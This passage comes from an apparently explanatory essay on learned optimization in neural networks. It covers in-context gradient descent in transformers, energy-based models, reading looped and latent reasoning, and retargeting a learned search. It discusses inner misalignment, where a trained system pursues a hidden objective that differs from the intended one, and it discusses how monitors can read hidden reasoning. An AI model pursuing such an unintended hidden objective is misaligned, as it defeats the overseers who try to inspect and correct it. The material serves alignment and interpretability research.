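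Other pressures work against search. It takes time, and a feedforward network has a fixed number of layers in which to do it. If a step of the algorithm has to happen five times, the network generally has to learn it separately in five different layers. Recurrent networks avoid this by reusing the same weights. Hubinger and colleagues expect networks that can store intermediate results to be more likely to learn optimization.

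### Gradient descent inside a transformer

The best evidence of learned optimization in feedforward networks comes from research on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. One explanation is that the model runs a learning algorithm as it processes the prompt.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single layer is enough for one step of such an algorithm. Suppose a prompt contains n examples, each with an input x_i and an answer y_i, followed by a new input x_q. Take a linear model y = Wx, start it at W = 0, and make one gradient step of size η on its average squared error over the examples (halved, as before). The model's prediction for the new input is then

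(η / n) · Σ y_i (x_i · x_q).

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, can compute the same sum. An attention layer multiplies the current token's query by the key of each other token, and uses the results as weights in a sum of those tokens' values. If the keys are the inputs x_i, the values are the answers y_i and the query is x_q, this sum equals the prediction above, up to a constant. This requires linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the function that standard attention uses to make the weights positive and add up to 1.

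For example, suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η is 0.4. The key-query products are 3 and 6, and the weighted sum of the values is 2 · 3 + 4 · 6 = 30. Multiplying by η/n = 0.2 gives 6, the right answer for doubling. If both examples are (1, 2), the same layer answers 2.4, because the slope of the loss is smaller and one step with the same η falls well short of 6.

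This construction shows what a transformer could do. To see what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each, never repeating a problem. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best step size. After correcting for scale, they found that its weights also matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. When they applied the layer repeatedly with a damping factor, its error fell just as it does under repeated gradient descent.

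Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched the performance of a five-layer network by letting each step also transform the inputs, which makes the remaining problem easier for gradient descent. But they had to tune ten numbers to do so, and mixing the trained weights with the constructed ones now raised the loss. The evidence that the deeper networks run this algorithm therefore comes more from their behaviour than from their weights.

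These networks were trained only to learn from examples, so it isn't very surprising that they learned a learning algorithm. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) used a setup closer to language model training, in which networks only had to predict the next item in a sequence. Each sequence came from a simulated system with its own hidden rule for moving between states. A single linear layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly, this time to reduce the errors that a candidate rule would have made on the sequence so far.

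They also trained standard seven-layer transformers, including the softmax. The first layer learned to join neighbouring items into pairs of "state" and "next state", which the later layers could use as training examples. The internal values of those later layers then contained better and better predictions of the next item. As the sequence got longer, the error fell in nearly the same way as it did for seven steps of an optimization algorithm that they had worked out on paper. This agreement is more impressive because they had tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the transformer.

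Even in these small networks, the algorithm is hard to work out. For a six-layer linear network, von Oswald and colleagues found a formula that described the network well using 16 numbers for each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) instead of 3,200. They could not interpret the formula directly as an optimization method, so they used probes, which are simple models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the quantity can be recovered from those values, but not that the network uses it.

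One of their findings is a small example of an inner objective that suits the training data but not a new task. They gave the trained sequence predictors a list of regression examples, with each input followed by its answer. The networks paired every item with the next one, as they had learned to do. This correctly linked each input to its answer, but it also linked each answer to the next, unrelated input, and the networks fitted both kinds of pairs. The networks' error rose at first as they saw more examples, then fell.

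### When training gets there and when it doesn't

These experiments don't show under what conditions training produces a model that performs gradient descent. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved a partial answer for one linear attention layer in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*. In their sequences, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix that rotates each coordinate in the complex plane without changing its magnitude. They also assumed that the layer's weights start in a particular diagonal pattern.

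Whether training produces gradient descent depends on the distribution of each sequence's first vector. If its coordinates are drawn independently from a distribution such as a normal with mean zero, training converges to a model that takes exactly one gradient step on the squared error, starting from W = 0.

The resulting layer still predicts badly. For normally distributed starting vectors, its prediction is on average only a fifth of the true next value, however much context it has. Training fixes one step size for all sequences, but a coordinate of size s needs a step of 1/s² to reach the right answer, and the sizes vary. If each starting vector has a single nonzero entry, of the same size in every vector, one step size works for all of them and the layer predicts correctly. So training can produce a layer that does optimize, but too weakly for the task.

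Training with other starting vectors gives different results. Zheng and colleagues proved that when every sequence begins with a vector of ones, training doesn't end at plain gradient descent. In simulations it ended at something close to preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a learned matrix before taking the step. To get plain gradient descent, they had to keep certain weights fixed during training.

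Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues extended the theory to several steps in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (2024). They studied a linear transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly to regression problems with normally distributed data, with most of its weights held at zero. The best setting of the remaining weights makes each loop one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Under somewhat narrower assumptions, training gets close to this setting.

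The negative result of Zheng and colleagues is less damaging to the general idea than it may sound, because preconditioned descent is still optimization. The definition of an optimizer is a bigger problem. A single attention layer evaluates a formula that a mathematician can derive by taking one gradient step. It doesn't compare candidates, store W as a separate set of numbers, or compute the squared error it supposedly reduces. Von Oswald and colleagues call this mesa-optimization, but if the objective must be "explicitly represented within the system", one layer looks closer to the bottle cap. The seven-layer networks fit the definition better, since they seem to improve an estimate over several layers, though their objective also has to be inferred.

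### What is known about large language models

All of this evidence comes from small transformers on synthetic problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expected linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Since then, the theory has moved closer to real models. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with ordinary softmax attention may learn to classify by a form of gradient descent that weights examples by their similarity to the new input. Other researchers have argued that pretrained GPT-style models in effect fine-tune themselves as they read a prompt.

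There is still little evidence that large models work this way. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 on regression problems given as examples in the prompt and found them capable. That result doesn't show which algorithm the models use, and the paper calls the role of gradient descent in pretrained models a matter of debate. *Learning without training* (2025) still described the idea as a prominent hypothesis.

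The main alternative is that the examples help a model retrieve something it learned in training. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) separates three possibilities: the model might merely recognize a familiar task, learn the task from the examples, or combine several familiar tasks into a new one. Large models could handle a deliberately altered task, which rules out mere recognition. The paper favours the explanation that they combine familiar tasks.

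Studies of models' internals also suggest that gradient descent is not the main mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt, as summarized in *When Context Sticks* (2026), compared two kinds of attention head across several language models. Induction heads find an earlier passage like the current one and copy what followed it. Function-vector heads produce a compact code for the task that the examples illustrate. In the larger models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads. Looking up a code for a task involves no obvious search, although the layers that produce or use the code might do some optimization.

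*Learning without training* cites earlier work claiming that real in-context learning seems to emerge in large models only when the training data are diverse enough. This fits the toy model of search, since we would expect it if a larger N makes it worthwhile to learn at run time. But we would expect the same of any other general method for handling new tasks, so it's weak evidence for optimization in particular.

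### Attention as a step down an energy

A separate line of work asks whether attention layers already lower an energy, whatever they have learned. Here the moving variable is the current token's hidden vector z, and the vectors h_i of the tokens it attends to stay fixed. A standard attention layer with one head changes z like this:

z ← z + Σ p_i V h_i

The weights p_i are the softmax of the scores zᵀW h_i / T. The matrix W combines the query and key weights, V holds the value weights, and T is a constant. Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer*, compare this with a gradient step on the energy

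F(z) = −T log Σ exp(zᵀW h_i / T).

This energy is low when z points in the same direction as at least one of the vectors W h_i. Its gradient is −Σ p_i W h_i, so a gradient descent step of size η adds η Σ p_i W h_i to z. This is exactly the attention update if V = ηW.

In a one-dimensional example, suppose W h_i is 1 for one earlier token and −1 for another, and let T and η be 1. The energy is then −log(e^z + e^−z), and the update adds tanh(z) to z. Starting from 0.5, z moves to about 0.96, and the energy falls from −0.81 to −1.10. If the layer repeated the step, the energy would keep falling, because it has no minimum. Ren and colleagues avoid this by limiting the length of the vectors, in which case the minimum may lie at the limit.

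Ordinary transformers don't satisfy V = ηW because training sets the value weights separately, which Ren and colleagues note makes the model more flexible. If V were −W in the example, the layer would move z from 0.5 to about 0.04 and the energy would rise. One could then say that the layer descends −F instead. But for most choices of V in higher dimensions, the layer isn't doing gradient descent on any energy because, as in the two-unit equilibrium model, the rates at which different coordinates influence each other don't match.

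Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, built transformers that do satisfy the condition. In each attention head, the key weights double as value weights and the query weights double as output weights. They found a similar energy for the layers between attention layers, again by sharing weights. The complete models reached a perplexity comparable to that of standard ones with about half as many attention parameters and two thirds as many parameters in the other layers. The largest models compared had hundreds of millions of parameters.

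Their results give some evidence that the energy describes what the layer does. If a layer takes a gradient step, a second step within the same layer should help, and it consistently did, while applying an ordinary layer twice gave little or no gain. Three or more steps brought no consistent improvement, possibly because training through many steps is difficult. Xu and colleagues also say that a single step rarely reaches a well-optimized state.

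Ren and colleagues used the energy to get ideas for better layers. If attention is gradient descent, a faster version of gradient descent should make a better attention layer. They used one such version, Nesterov acceleration, and at 160 million parameters their model needed 15.7 percent fewer training tokens to match standard attention. However, they put the ordinary attention output into the formula where the slope of the energy should go. The new layers therefore aren't guaranteed to lower F, and the gain may come from the extra connections between layers that the formula adds. Ren and colleagues call the energy "merely an interpretation" of an implicit objective.

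Any layer can be interpreted as minimizing an energy, since the squared distance to its own output counts as one, but that energy predicts nothing. Hubinger and colleagues make the same observation about behaviour. A bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective "behave as this bottle cap does", but the objective is useless because one must already know what the cap does to write it down. An energy is informative only if it rules out some behaviour. The shared-weight energies do, since they constrain the weights and predict that a second step will help.

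Even the informative energies are of very little use for identifying goals. A low F means that one token's vector lines up with those of other tokens. Each layer has its own F, which changes with the text, so the network as a whole isn't descending any single F. A model could lower all of these energies while writing either a truthful answer or a false one.

### Where the contrast lies

Feedforward networks and networks that search can therefore both optimize during inference. A stack of layers can learn to carry out a few steps of gradient descent, and a short search, like the single step of *OpenEBFM*, amounts to a few more layers.

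Built-in and learned search differ much more in what an engineer can inspect and change. In an Energy-Based Transformer, the energy is a number that the program can print, so an engineer can plot it, add a term to it, or run the search for longer. In the transformers of von Oswald and colleagues, the squared error appears nowhere, so researchers had to guess the objective and then test the guess. This worked very well for one layer and became difficult by the sixth. The number of layers also limits the number of search steps, unless the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, as chatbots do when they reason in text.

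The objectives also differ in scope. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives extend to the real world. The learned optimizers in this research fit a line to the numbers in a prompt, and the fitted line doesn't persist after the prompt ends. They show that training can produce optimization that no one explicitly built in, which was mostly a conjecture in 2019, but not that it produces plans or lasting goals.

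A model with built-in search may also contain a learned one. The network that computes the energy in an Energy-Based Transformer is a transformer with many layers, and it could learn to optimize something internally as it computes that single number. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that strong built-in search would make training less likely to produce another search, but none of these experiments tested that. An engineer who reads the model's energy knows what the outer search is lowering, but may not know how the network computed it.

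## Whether an explicit objective is easier to inspect

A built-in objective is easy to find, but people who call such a network "inspectable" may mean any of four things. An engineer might be able to:

- locate the objective, by pointing to the part of the program that computes it;
- query it, by feeding in a candidate and reading the score;
- understand it as a whole, well enough to predict which candidates will score well without trying them;
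- edit it, so that the network pursues something else and still works.

The doubling energy, ½(y − 2x)², can be located, queried, understood and edited. Anyone can find the formula, calculate that y = 5 has an energy of 4.5 when x = 1, see that the energy is always lowest when y is twice x, and replace the 2 with a 3. In an Energy-Based Transformer, a trained network replaces the formula. An engineer can still locate and query the energy, but the design doesn't ensure that they can understand or edit it.

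Being able to query an explicit objective for the score of any candidate output is less of an advantage for language, because an ordinary transformer already gives a probability for every possible next token in one pass. The benefit is clearer for images and video, where a feedforward network typically returns one predicted frame with no score, while an energy-based model can score any frame it receives.

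### Why the energy may not predict the answer

A deep network computes the energy in these models, so the energy is as hard to understand as any other deep network. Existing interpretability tools may help, since the network is a transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research that explains transformers by their internal mechanisms, lists applying these methods to other designs as an open problem. This problem is a greater obstacle when another kind of network computes the energy.

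The energy value is also hard to interpret, because any increasing transformation of the energy, such as multiplying it by ten or cubing it, has its minimum at the same candidate. An energy of 3 therefore means little by itself, except that the candidate ranks above one with an energy of 4.

Comparisons of energy between inputs are even less reliable. If we add to the energy an amount c(x) that depends only on the input, the slopes with respect to y don't change, so every step of the search stays the same. Neither of the main training methods penalizes this change, because training through the descent uses only the slopes, and in direct fitting c(x) cancels out when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. An engineer who sets an alarm for energies above some threshold therefore can't assume that the threshold means the same thing for two different inputs.

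Even perfect knowledge of the energy may not be enough to predict the output. Take an energy with two valleys,

E(y) = y⁴/4 + y³/3 − y² + 8/3,

whose slope is y(y − 1)(y + 2). The deep valley is at y = −2, where the energy is 0. A shallow one is at y = 1, where the energy is 2.25, and the ridge between them is at y = 0. The table shows two searches with a step size of 0.2.

| Step | y, starting from 0.5 | Energy | y, starting from −0.5 | Energy |
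|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.47 | −0.50 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 2.40 | −0.73 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.32 | −1.04 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.28 | −1.45 | 0.65 |

Someone who knew only the energy would predict an answer of −2. A network that stops after three steps returns 0.85 or −1.45, depending on where it started. With more steps, the search on the right reaches −2, but the one on the left settles at 1 however long it runs.

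To predict the answer, one needs to know the starting point, the step size and the number of steps as well as the energy. For example, cubing this energy doesn't change the minimum or the ranking of the candidates, but it makes the slopes much steeper, so the first step from 0.5 lands at about 2.8, far outside both valleys.

The Energy-Based Transformer can run several searches and keep the candidate with the lowest energy, which makes the energy a better guide. If five searches start at random points between −1 and 1 and run until they settle, at least one reaches the deep valley in 31 cases out of 32.

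### What token energies reveal

Energies seem to track difficulty, which is somewhat surprising because training doesn't force them to be comparable between inputs. Gladstone and colleagues plotted the energy of each word in two short texts during the search. Easy words such as "the", "is" and "but" had low energies throughout. Harder ones such as "quick", "research" and "problem" had higher energies that settled less easily. In a video, the energy was high while the frame was mostly empty, fell when someone brought a blue garment into view, and rose again when it was gone.

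Gladstone and colleagues conclude that energy correlates strongly with how hard the data are to predict. Their examples, two texts and one video, are too few to show how reliable the correlation is. For text, an ordinary transformer's probabilities already measure that difficulty.

Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026) ran a much larger test in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, using about 960,000 measurements from three sets of reading data. They tested whether the energies in *NRGPT*, where each pass through a repeated block follows the slope of an energy, predict how long people take to read each word. They compared these energies with surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability. The table shows how much each measure improved a statistical model that already included word length, word frequency and position, with higher numbers being better.

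| Measure | Natural Stories, self-paced reading | UCL, eye tracking | UCL, self-paced reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 552 | 155 | 1 (not significant) |
| Energy at step 5 | 203 | 8 | 28 |
| Energy at step 6 | 6 (wrong direction) | 386 | 5 (wrong direction) |
| Surprisal and energy at step 5 | 687 | 166 | 28 |

The energy at step 5 contains information that surprisal lacks, since adding it improved the fit in all three sets. But the relation between energy and reading speed depends on the step. At step 6, the network's last, it reversed in two of the three sets, and higher energy went with faster reading. Dotlačil and Takmaz looked closely at step 5 because the energy had levelled off there in their example sentences, before a bigger jump at step 6. The energy isn't guaranteed to fall steadily, because the trained model doesn't have to satisfy the conditions in the proof by Dehmamy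 and colleagues.

Dotlačil and Takmaz also compared the model's energy on 24 pairs of sentences like "the firemen that called the residents" and "the firemen that the residents called". People read the verb more slowly in the second version. The model's surprisal at the verb was the same in both versions, but its energy at step 5 was 55 units higher in the second. At step 6 the difference was no longer significant.

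Because people wrote the formula for this energy, they could break that difference into parts. One part of the energy comes from attention. For a single attention head it is, up to a constant factor,

−log Σ exp(s_i) = −(average score) − (entropy),

where s_i is the score for how well earlier word i matches the current one. The average gives more weight to the words that receive more attention, and the entropy measures how widely the attention spreads. In the harder sentences, the matches were worse, which raised the energy by about 51 units. Attention also spread more widely, which lowered it by about 4, and the layer's other component added about 9.

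A single number can hide such differences. If two earlier words both have a score of 0, the attention energy is −0.69. The energy is also −0.69 if one word has a score of 0.69 and the other an extremely low one. The network splits its attention between two mediocre matches in the first case and concentrates on one good match in the second, but nobody could tell from the energy alone which case it was. The Energy-Based Transformer has no such formula, because its energy is the direct output of the last layer.

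### Learned rewards as a precedent

Researchers have worked for longer with another explicit objective that a network computes, the learned reward function. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect reward. When developers can't write down the reward they want, they train a network to infer it from human behaviour or feedback. Like an energy function, a learned reward function is easy to locate and query, so it should be easy to understand if those two properties are enough.

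Explicit objectives don't seem to be easier to inspect. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. They found that learned rewards often work in surprising ways that depend on incidental features of the environment. The methods were also unreliable, because they often highlighted changes in the reward that didn't matter. Michaud and colleagues suggest that interpreting rewards may need quite different methods from interpreting the agents that pursue them.

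Very different reward functions can favour the same behaviour. Suppose an agent always goes from room A to room B and then chooses between rooms C and D. One reward function gives 1 for entering C and 2 for entering D. Another gives 5 for entering B, then −4 for C or −3 for D. The totals are the same, so both make D the better choice. But someone reading the second would probably think the goal was to reach B and that both C and D were bad.

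*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) deals with this by rewriting a learned reward as a simpler equivalent one before displaying it. The simplified versions were often much easier to understand. One could treat an energy similarly, for instance by subtracting the lowest value found for each input. That would remove the arbitrary term c(x) but leave the rest as complicated as before.

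Designers can also make the objective simple from the start. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes earlier work that learned rewards as decision trees, which people can read as a series of yes-or-no questions. The paper warns that this can reduce performance, and instead explains rewards after training. The same trade-off probably applies to energies, because a short formula is easier to read, but people trained a large network because they couldn't find a short formula that worked.

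### Reading networks that have no written objective

To say that explicit objectives make networks easier to inspect, we also need to know how well people can inspect networks without them. Looped language models, for example, apply the same block of layers several times to each token, like a deep equilibrium model. They usually have no energy function, but their intermediate states are still partly readable.

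Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, studied eight looped models with roughly 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. Every loop ends at the same place in the network, so the model's own output layers can turn the state after any loop into a prediction. In six of the eight models, 76 to 89 percent of the generated tokens had already reached their final top choice after the first loop. In Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, a third of the tokens had done so after one loop, and reaching 90 percent took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

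More loops didn't always help. The model Ouro-1.4B was trained with four loops, and when it ran for six, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 0.605 to 0.580. In two Ouro models tuned for reasoning, the prediction loss was 5 percent and 22 percent higher after the last loop than after the first. Olszowiec and colleagues could detect this only because they knew the true next token. Measuring an energy wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem. In the doubling network whose training settled on w ≈ 2.286, extra steps kept lowering the energy while the answer got worse.

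Reading the states inside a loop is harder. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn small arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and decoded the output of each of the four blocks in its loop in two ways. One method applied the model's final vocabulary layer directly, and the other first passed the state through the two blocks that normally follow the loop. For the last block in the loop, the direct method gave words like "friendships" and "impulse", while the other gave digits. For the first block, the results were reversed. This fits with the findings of Olszowiec and colleagues, who read each state at the end of the loop through the model's full output path.

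Lu and colleagues tested whether Huginn worked out an intermediate result before the final one. They used 67 problems that the model had solved and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result should have become likely before the final one did, but the likelihood of both rose quickly during the first few loops. Lu and colleagues note that the steps may still be there in a form their tools can't detect. Looping was also a poor substitute for writing out the reasoning. On a test of grade-school mathematics, going from 4 loops to 32 raised accuracy from 3.1 to 4.9 percent, compared with 24.9 percent when the model wrote out its steps.

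Other models do their hidden reasoning in a form that is easier to decode. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two designs, Coconut and CODI, built on language models with 124 million and about 1 billion parameters. Before answering, these models take six steps in which they feed their last hidden state back in as if it were the next token, without producing text. They have no energy function and don't loop their layers.

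When Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed the hidden steps, the models almost always gave the same answers on two tests of logical reasoning. The steps did matter on grade-school mathematics, so the researchers tried to decode them there. One problem was to find how long it takes to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The hidden states of one Coconut model decoded to 30, then 40, then 70, the numbers a person would write down.

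When the search could take numbers from the question as well as from the hidden states, it found a complete standard solution for 65 to 93 percent of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model. With the hidden states alone, the rate fell to between 8 and 17 percent for three of the four models, because their hidden states contained the result of each step but usually not the numbers that went into it. The search found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2 to 8 percent of the time, so the decoding wasn't loose enough to find just any solution.

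Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't require the solution in advance. It constructs a possible step from the decoded numbers, changes one of the numbers in the question, and checks whether the decoded result changes as it should. For the smaller Coconut model, this found a complete chain of reasoning behind 93 percent of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three checks, and 67 percent if each had to pass all three. The success rate was much lower for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points, so a failure to decode the reasoning may itself be a useful warning.

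The result is encouraging, but it probably depends on how the models learned. Both designs learn from written solutions, which hidden steps then replace. A model that learned to reason in hidden steps without such examples might be much harder to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also stress that finding a solution in the hidden states doesn't prove the model used it.

### Changing a plan without finding the goal

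Researchers have gone further with a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network is recurrent and learned by trial and error. Its designers didn't give it a planning algorithm or a model of the game, but it solves more puzzles when it gets extra time to compute before its first move.

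Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the network's hidden state, which stores 32 numbers in each layer for every square of the board. They trained a linear probe to predict from each square's numbers whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another probe did the same for the player's own movements. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the network had to wait five moves, the routes became more accurate with each round of computation. They seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

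Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without edits, the network took the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and an arrow towards the long route at the start of that route. With these edits in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 percent of its levels and the box in 80.6 percent of its levels, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for random changes of similar size. In the first layer, edits to the box's route worked in only 56.2 percent of levels, compared with 31.5 percent for random changes.

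People can locate, read and edit a learned plan even though nobody built one in. The plan is distinct from the objective, though. The edits changed the route, but the network still put the boxes on the targets, and a new level would need new edits. Changing what the network does in every level would require finding whatever makes it select one plan over another.

Finding the objective has proved more difficult. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also found a plan that controls the network's actions, but could not train a probe to find the value of each plan. The value may exist in a form that the probe couldn't read, or the network may improve its plans by rules of thumb without computing a value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), from the same group, explains much of how the network represents and builds its plans.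 The network may well be planning without any separate objective that an engineer could replace.

### Pointing the search at a new target

If researchers did find such an objective, they could try to replace it. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes this as a way to align an AI system. The proposal, known as "retargeting the search", rests on two premises:

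- The system has an internal concept of something we would want it to aim for, such as human values or what the user intends. Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different minds tend to form the same concepts because the world has the same structure for all of them.
- Training has produced a general-purpose search, one that can work towards many different targets.

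Given both, researchers would find the concept and the search, then rewire the search to target the concept. This would remove the problem of inner alignment, because people would set the inner objective directly, but they would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth admits that the method isn't robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Researchers would probably also have to repeat the retargeting during training, so that a misaligned system doesn't appear before they intervene.

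In the discussion below the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that the systems we care about probably won't contain a search of this kind. He also pointed out that the proposal needs very good interpretability tools, whereas some other alignment methods can benefit from weak ones. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, it might help just to show that the opponent's reasoning involves pathogens.

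Shah's most important objection is about heuristics, the shortcuts that make a search practical. A system can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of the work is in coming up with those plans. If the heuristics that produce them suit the old objective, changing the objective may have little effect.

A* is a standard search algorithm that always explores the option with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance remaining. In a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10, a search from cell 5 to cell 10 can accurately estimate the remaining distance as 10 minus the cell's number. If the target changes to cell 0 but the estimate stays the same, cell 4 scores 1 + 6 = 7, while every cell to the right of the start scores 5. The search therefore explores all the way to cell 10 before it tries cell 4. If it can explore only six cells, including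 the starting cell, it ends at the old target.

Wentworth replies that a system can generate such estimates automatically by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but gives a rough estimate of how far there is to go, whatever the target. In the corridor, an estimate defined as "distance to the target" would change with the target, and the search would go straight to cell 0. Wentworth expects many heuristics to depend on the environment but not on the goal.

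Shah asked why training would produce a general search if the system only ever has one goal, since heuristics made for that goal would be more efficient. Wentworth answered that a capable system keeps breaking its problem into smaller ones and calls the same search on each of them, so the search has to handle many targets. To retarget the system, people would replace only the target of the outermost call. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this structure and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would then fail. He still expected real systems to be more specialized, with search playing a smaller part.

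Shah also doubted that one could retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought one probably could, because people already take on all sorts of unfamiliar tasks at work, though the result would pursue its target single-mindedly and wouldn't be much like a normal human.

Another participant gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. If someone wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its tables of solved endgames and its shortcuts for judging who is winning would be useless. A retargeted system might therefore lose to rivals that kept their specialized heuristics. Someone else replied that it might still do well enough if there isn't too much competition. The crux seems to be whether a retargeted system would keep enough of its ability. It wouldn't have to keep all of it, but nobody knows how much it would keep.

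### Which premises built-in search supplies

A built-in search removes part of the uncertainty in Wentworth's second premise, because engineers know that the search exists and where it is. Its rule, "follow the slope downhill", is also general, since it works on any energy function with a slope.

However, Shah's objection applies to the Energy-Based Transformer in a different form. Its energy is both the target and the heuristic, because the minimum defines the best candidate and the shape elsewhere has to guide the search there from random noise in two or three steps. If an engineer puts in a new energy with exactly the right minimum, the search may no longer reach it. For example, changing the energy in the three-step doubling network to ½(y − 3x)² puts the minimum at 3 when x = 1, but the network returns 2.625. More steps would fix this simple example. In a model whose candidate is a list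 of 50,277 scores, the new energy might have to be trained together with the search.

Adding a term to an energy is a milder edit, but its effect depends on the energy's scale, which otherwise doesn't change where the minimum is. Suppose a learned energy is (y − 2)² and an engineer adds y² to pull the answer towards 0. The minimum moves from y = 2 to y = 1. If training had produced 10(y − 2)² instead, the same addition would move the minimum only to about 1.82. The two learned energies rank all the candidates identically, so an engineer can't tell from the ranking how strong the added term needs to be.

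A built-in search doesn't support Wentworth's first premise. An energy function trained on text measures how well a continuation fits that text. To make the search optimize for what the user intends, people would need a part of the model that computes how well a candidate matches that intention, and the search design doesn't supply one.

A planner like the one LeCun proposes is better suited to retargeting, because people can change its cost function without changing its predictions. One commenter on Wentworth's post similarly suggests that programmers who write a system's search could find concepts in its world model and assign values to them by hand. The commenter lists several unsolved problems with this approach, including what happens in cases that a concept doesn't clearly cover and how to keep the system safe before it has learned the concepts.

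### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have trained an energy-based transformer and a feedforward one on the same data and tested which is easier for people to understand. The closest study is of looped models, which iterate but have no explicit objective. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four of these models, mostly using 256 grade-school mathematics problems. For a looped model called Parcae, they included a feedforward control with the same number of parameters, trained with a single pass through the block that Parcae repeats.

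Researchers measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In feedforward transformers, this spread changes from layer to layer in a characteristic order. Each loop of Parcae followed much the same order as the single pass of its control. Ouro's loops also resembled an ordinary feedforward model, but Huginn's didn't match any known one. So at least some findings about feedforward transformers seem to carry over to networks that iterate.

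A description of a looped network may stay accurate for only a limited number of loops. Three of the four models approached fixed points, while Ouro kept drifting. To study the difference, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with up to 16 loops and then ran them for as many as 128. The attention pattern stayed the same in a stable version but changed substantially in an unstable one, so a description of the unstable version at 16 loops would no longer have been accurate.

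This comparison can't show whether an explicit objective helps, because neither Parcae nor its control has one. A better test would be to plant the same fault in an energy-based model and a feedforward one, then ask people who don't know about it to look for faults. If they found it more often in the energy-based model because they could query the energy, that would be good evidence for the advantage that supporters of energy-based models expect.

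## Whether the objective learned is the one intended

An engineer who can find and query a network's inner objective may still not know whether it is the one people intended. The training objective may fail to capture what people want, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. Or it may capture what they want, but training produces a network that pursues something else, which is an inner alignment failure.

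Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in the search could make inner alignment failures less likely. Their argument has two premises:

- Built-in search lowers the benefit of learning another, hidden search. The more optimization the designers supply, the less the learned part of the network needs to do by itself.
- Built-in search leaves only the objective to be filled in, so people can write that objective themselves or train it directly.

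But they add that a learned objective remains underdetermined away from the training data, because many different objectives fit the data as well as the intended one does.

### Training an objective directly

When training produces a hidden search, nobody trains the hidden objective itself. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as one maximization inside another. Training looks for the weights θ that maximize

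O_train(π_θ), where π_θ is the behaviour π that maximizes O_inner(π | θ).

The training objective O_train scores only behaviour, so two inner objectives that lead to the same behaviour during training get the same score, however different they are.

Their example is an agent in a room with a button and a lamp. Pressing the button always turns on the lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent whose objective is light and an agent whose objective is button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The training data could be used to distinguish the two objectives, because the reward arrives when the lamp turns on, not when the button is pressed. But training based only on behaviour does not use this difference in timing.

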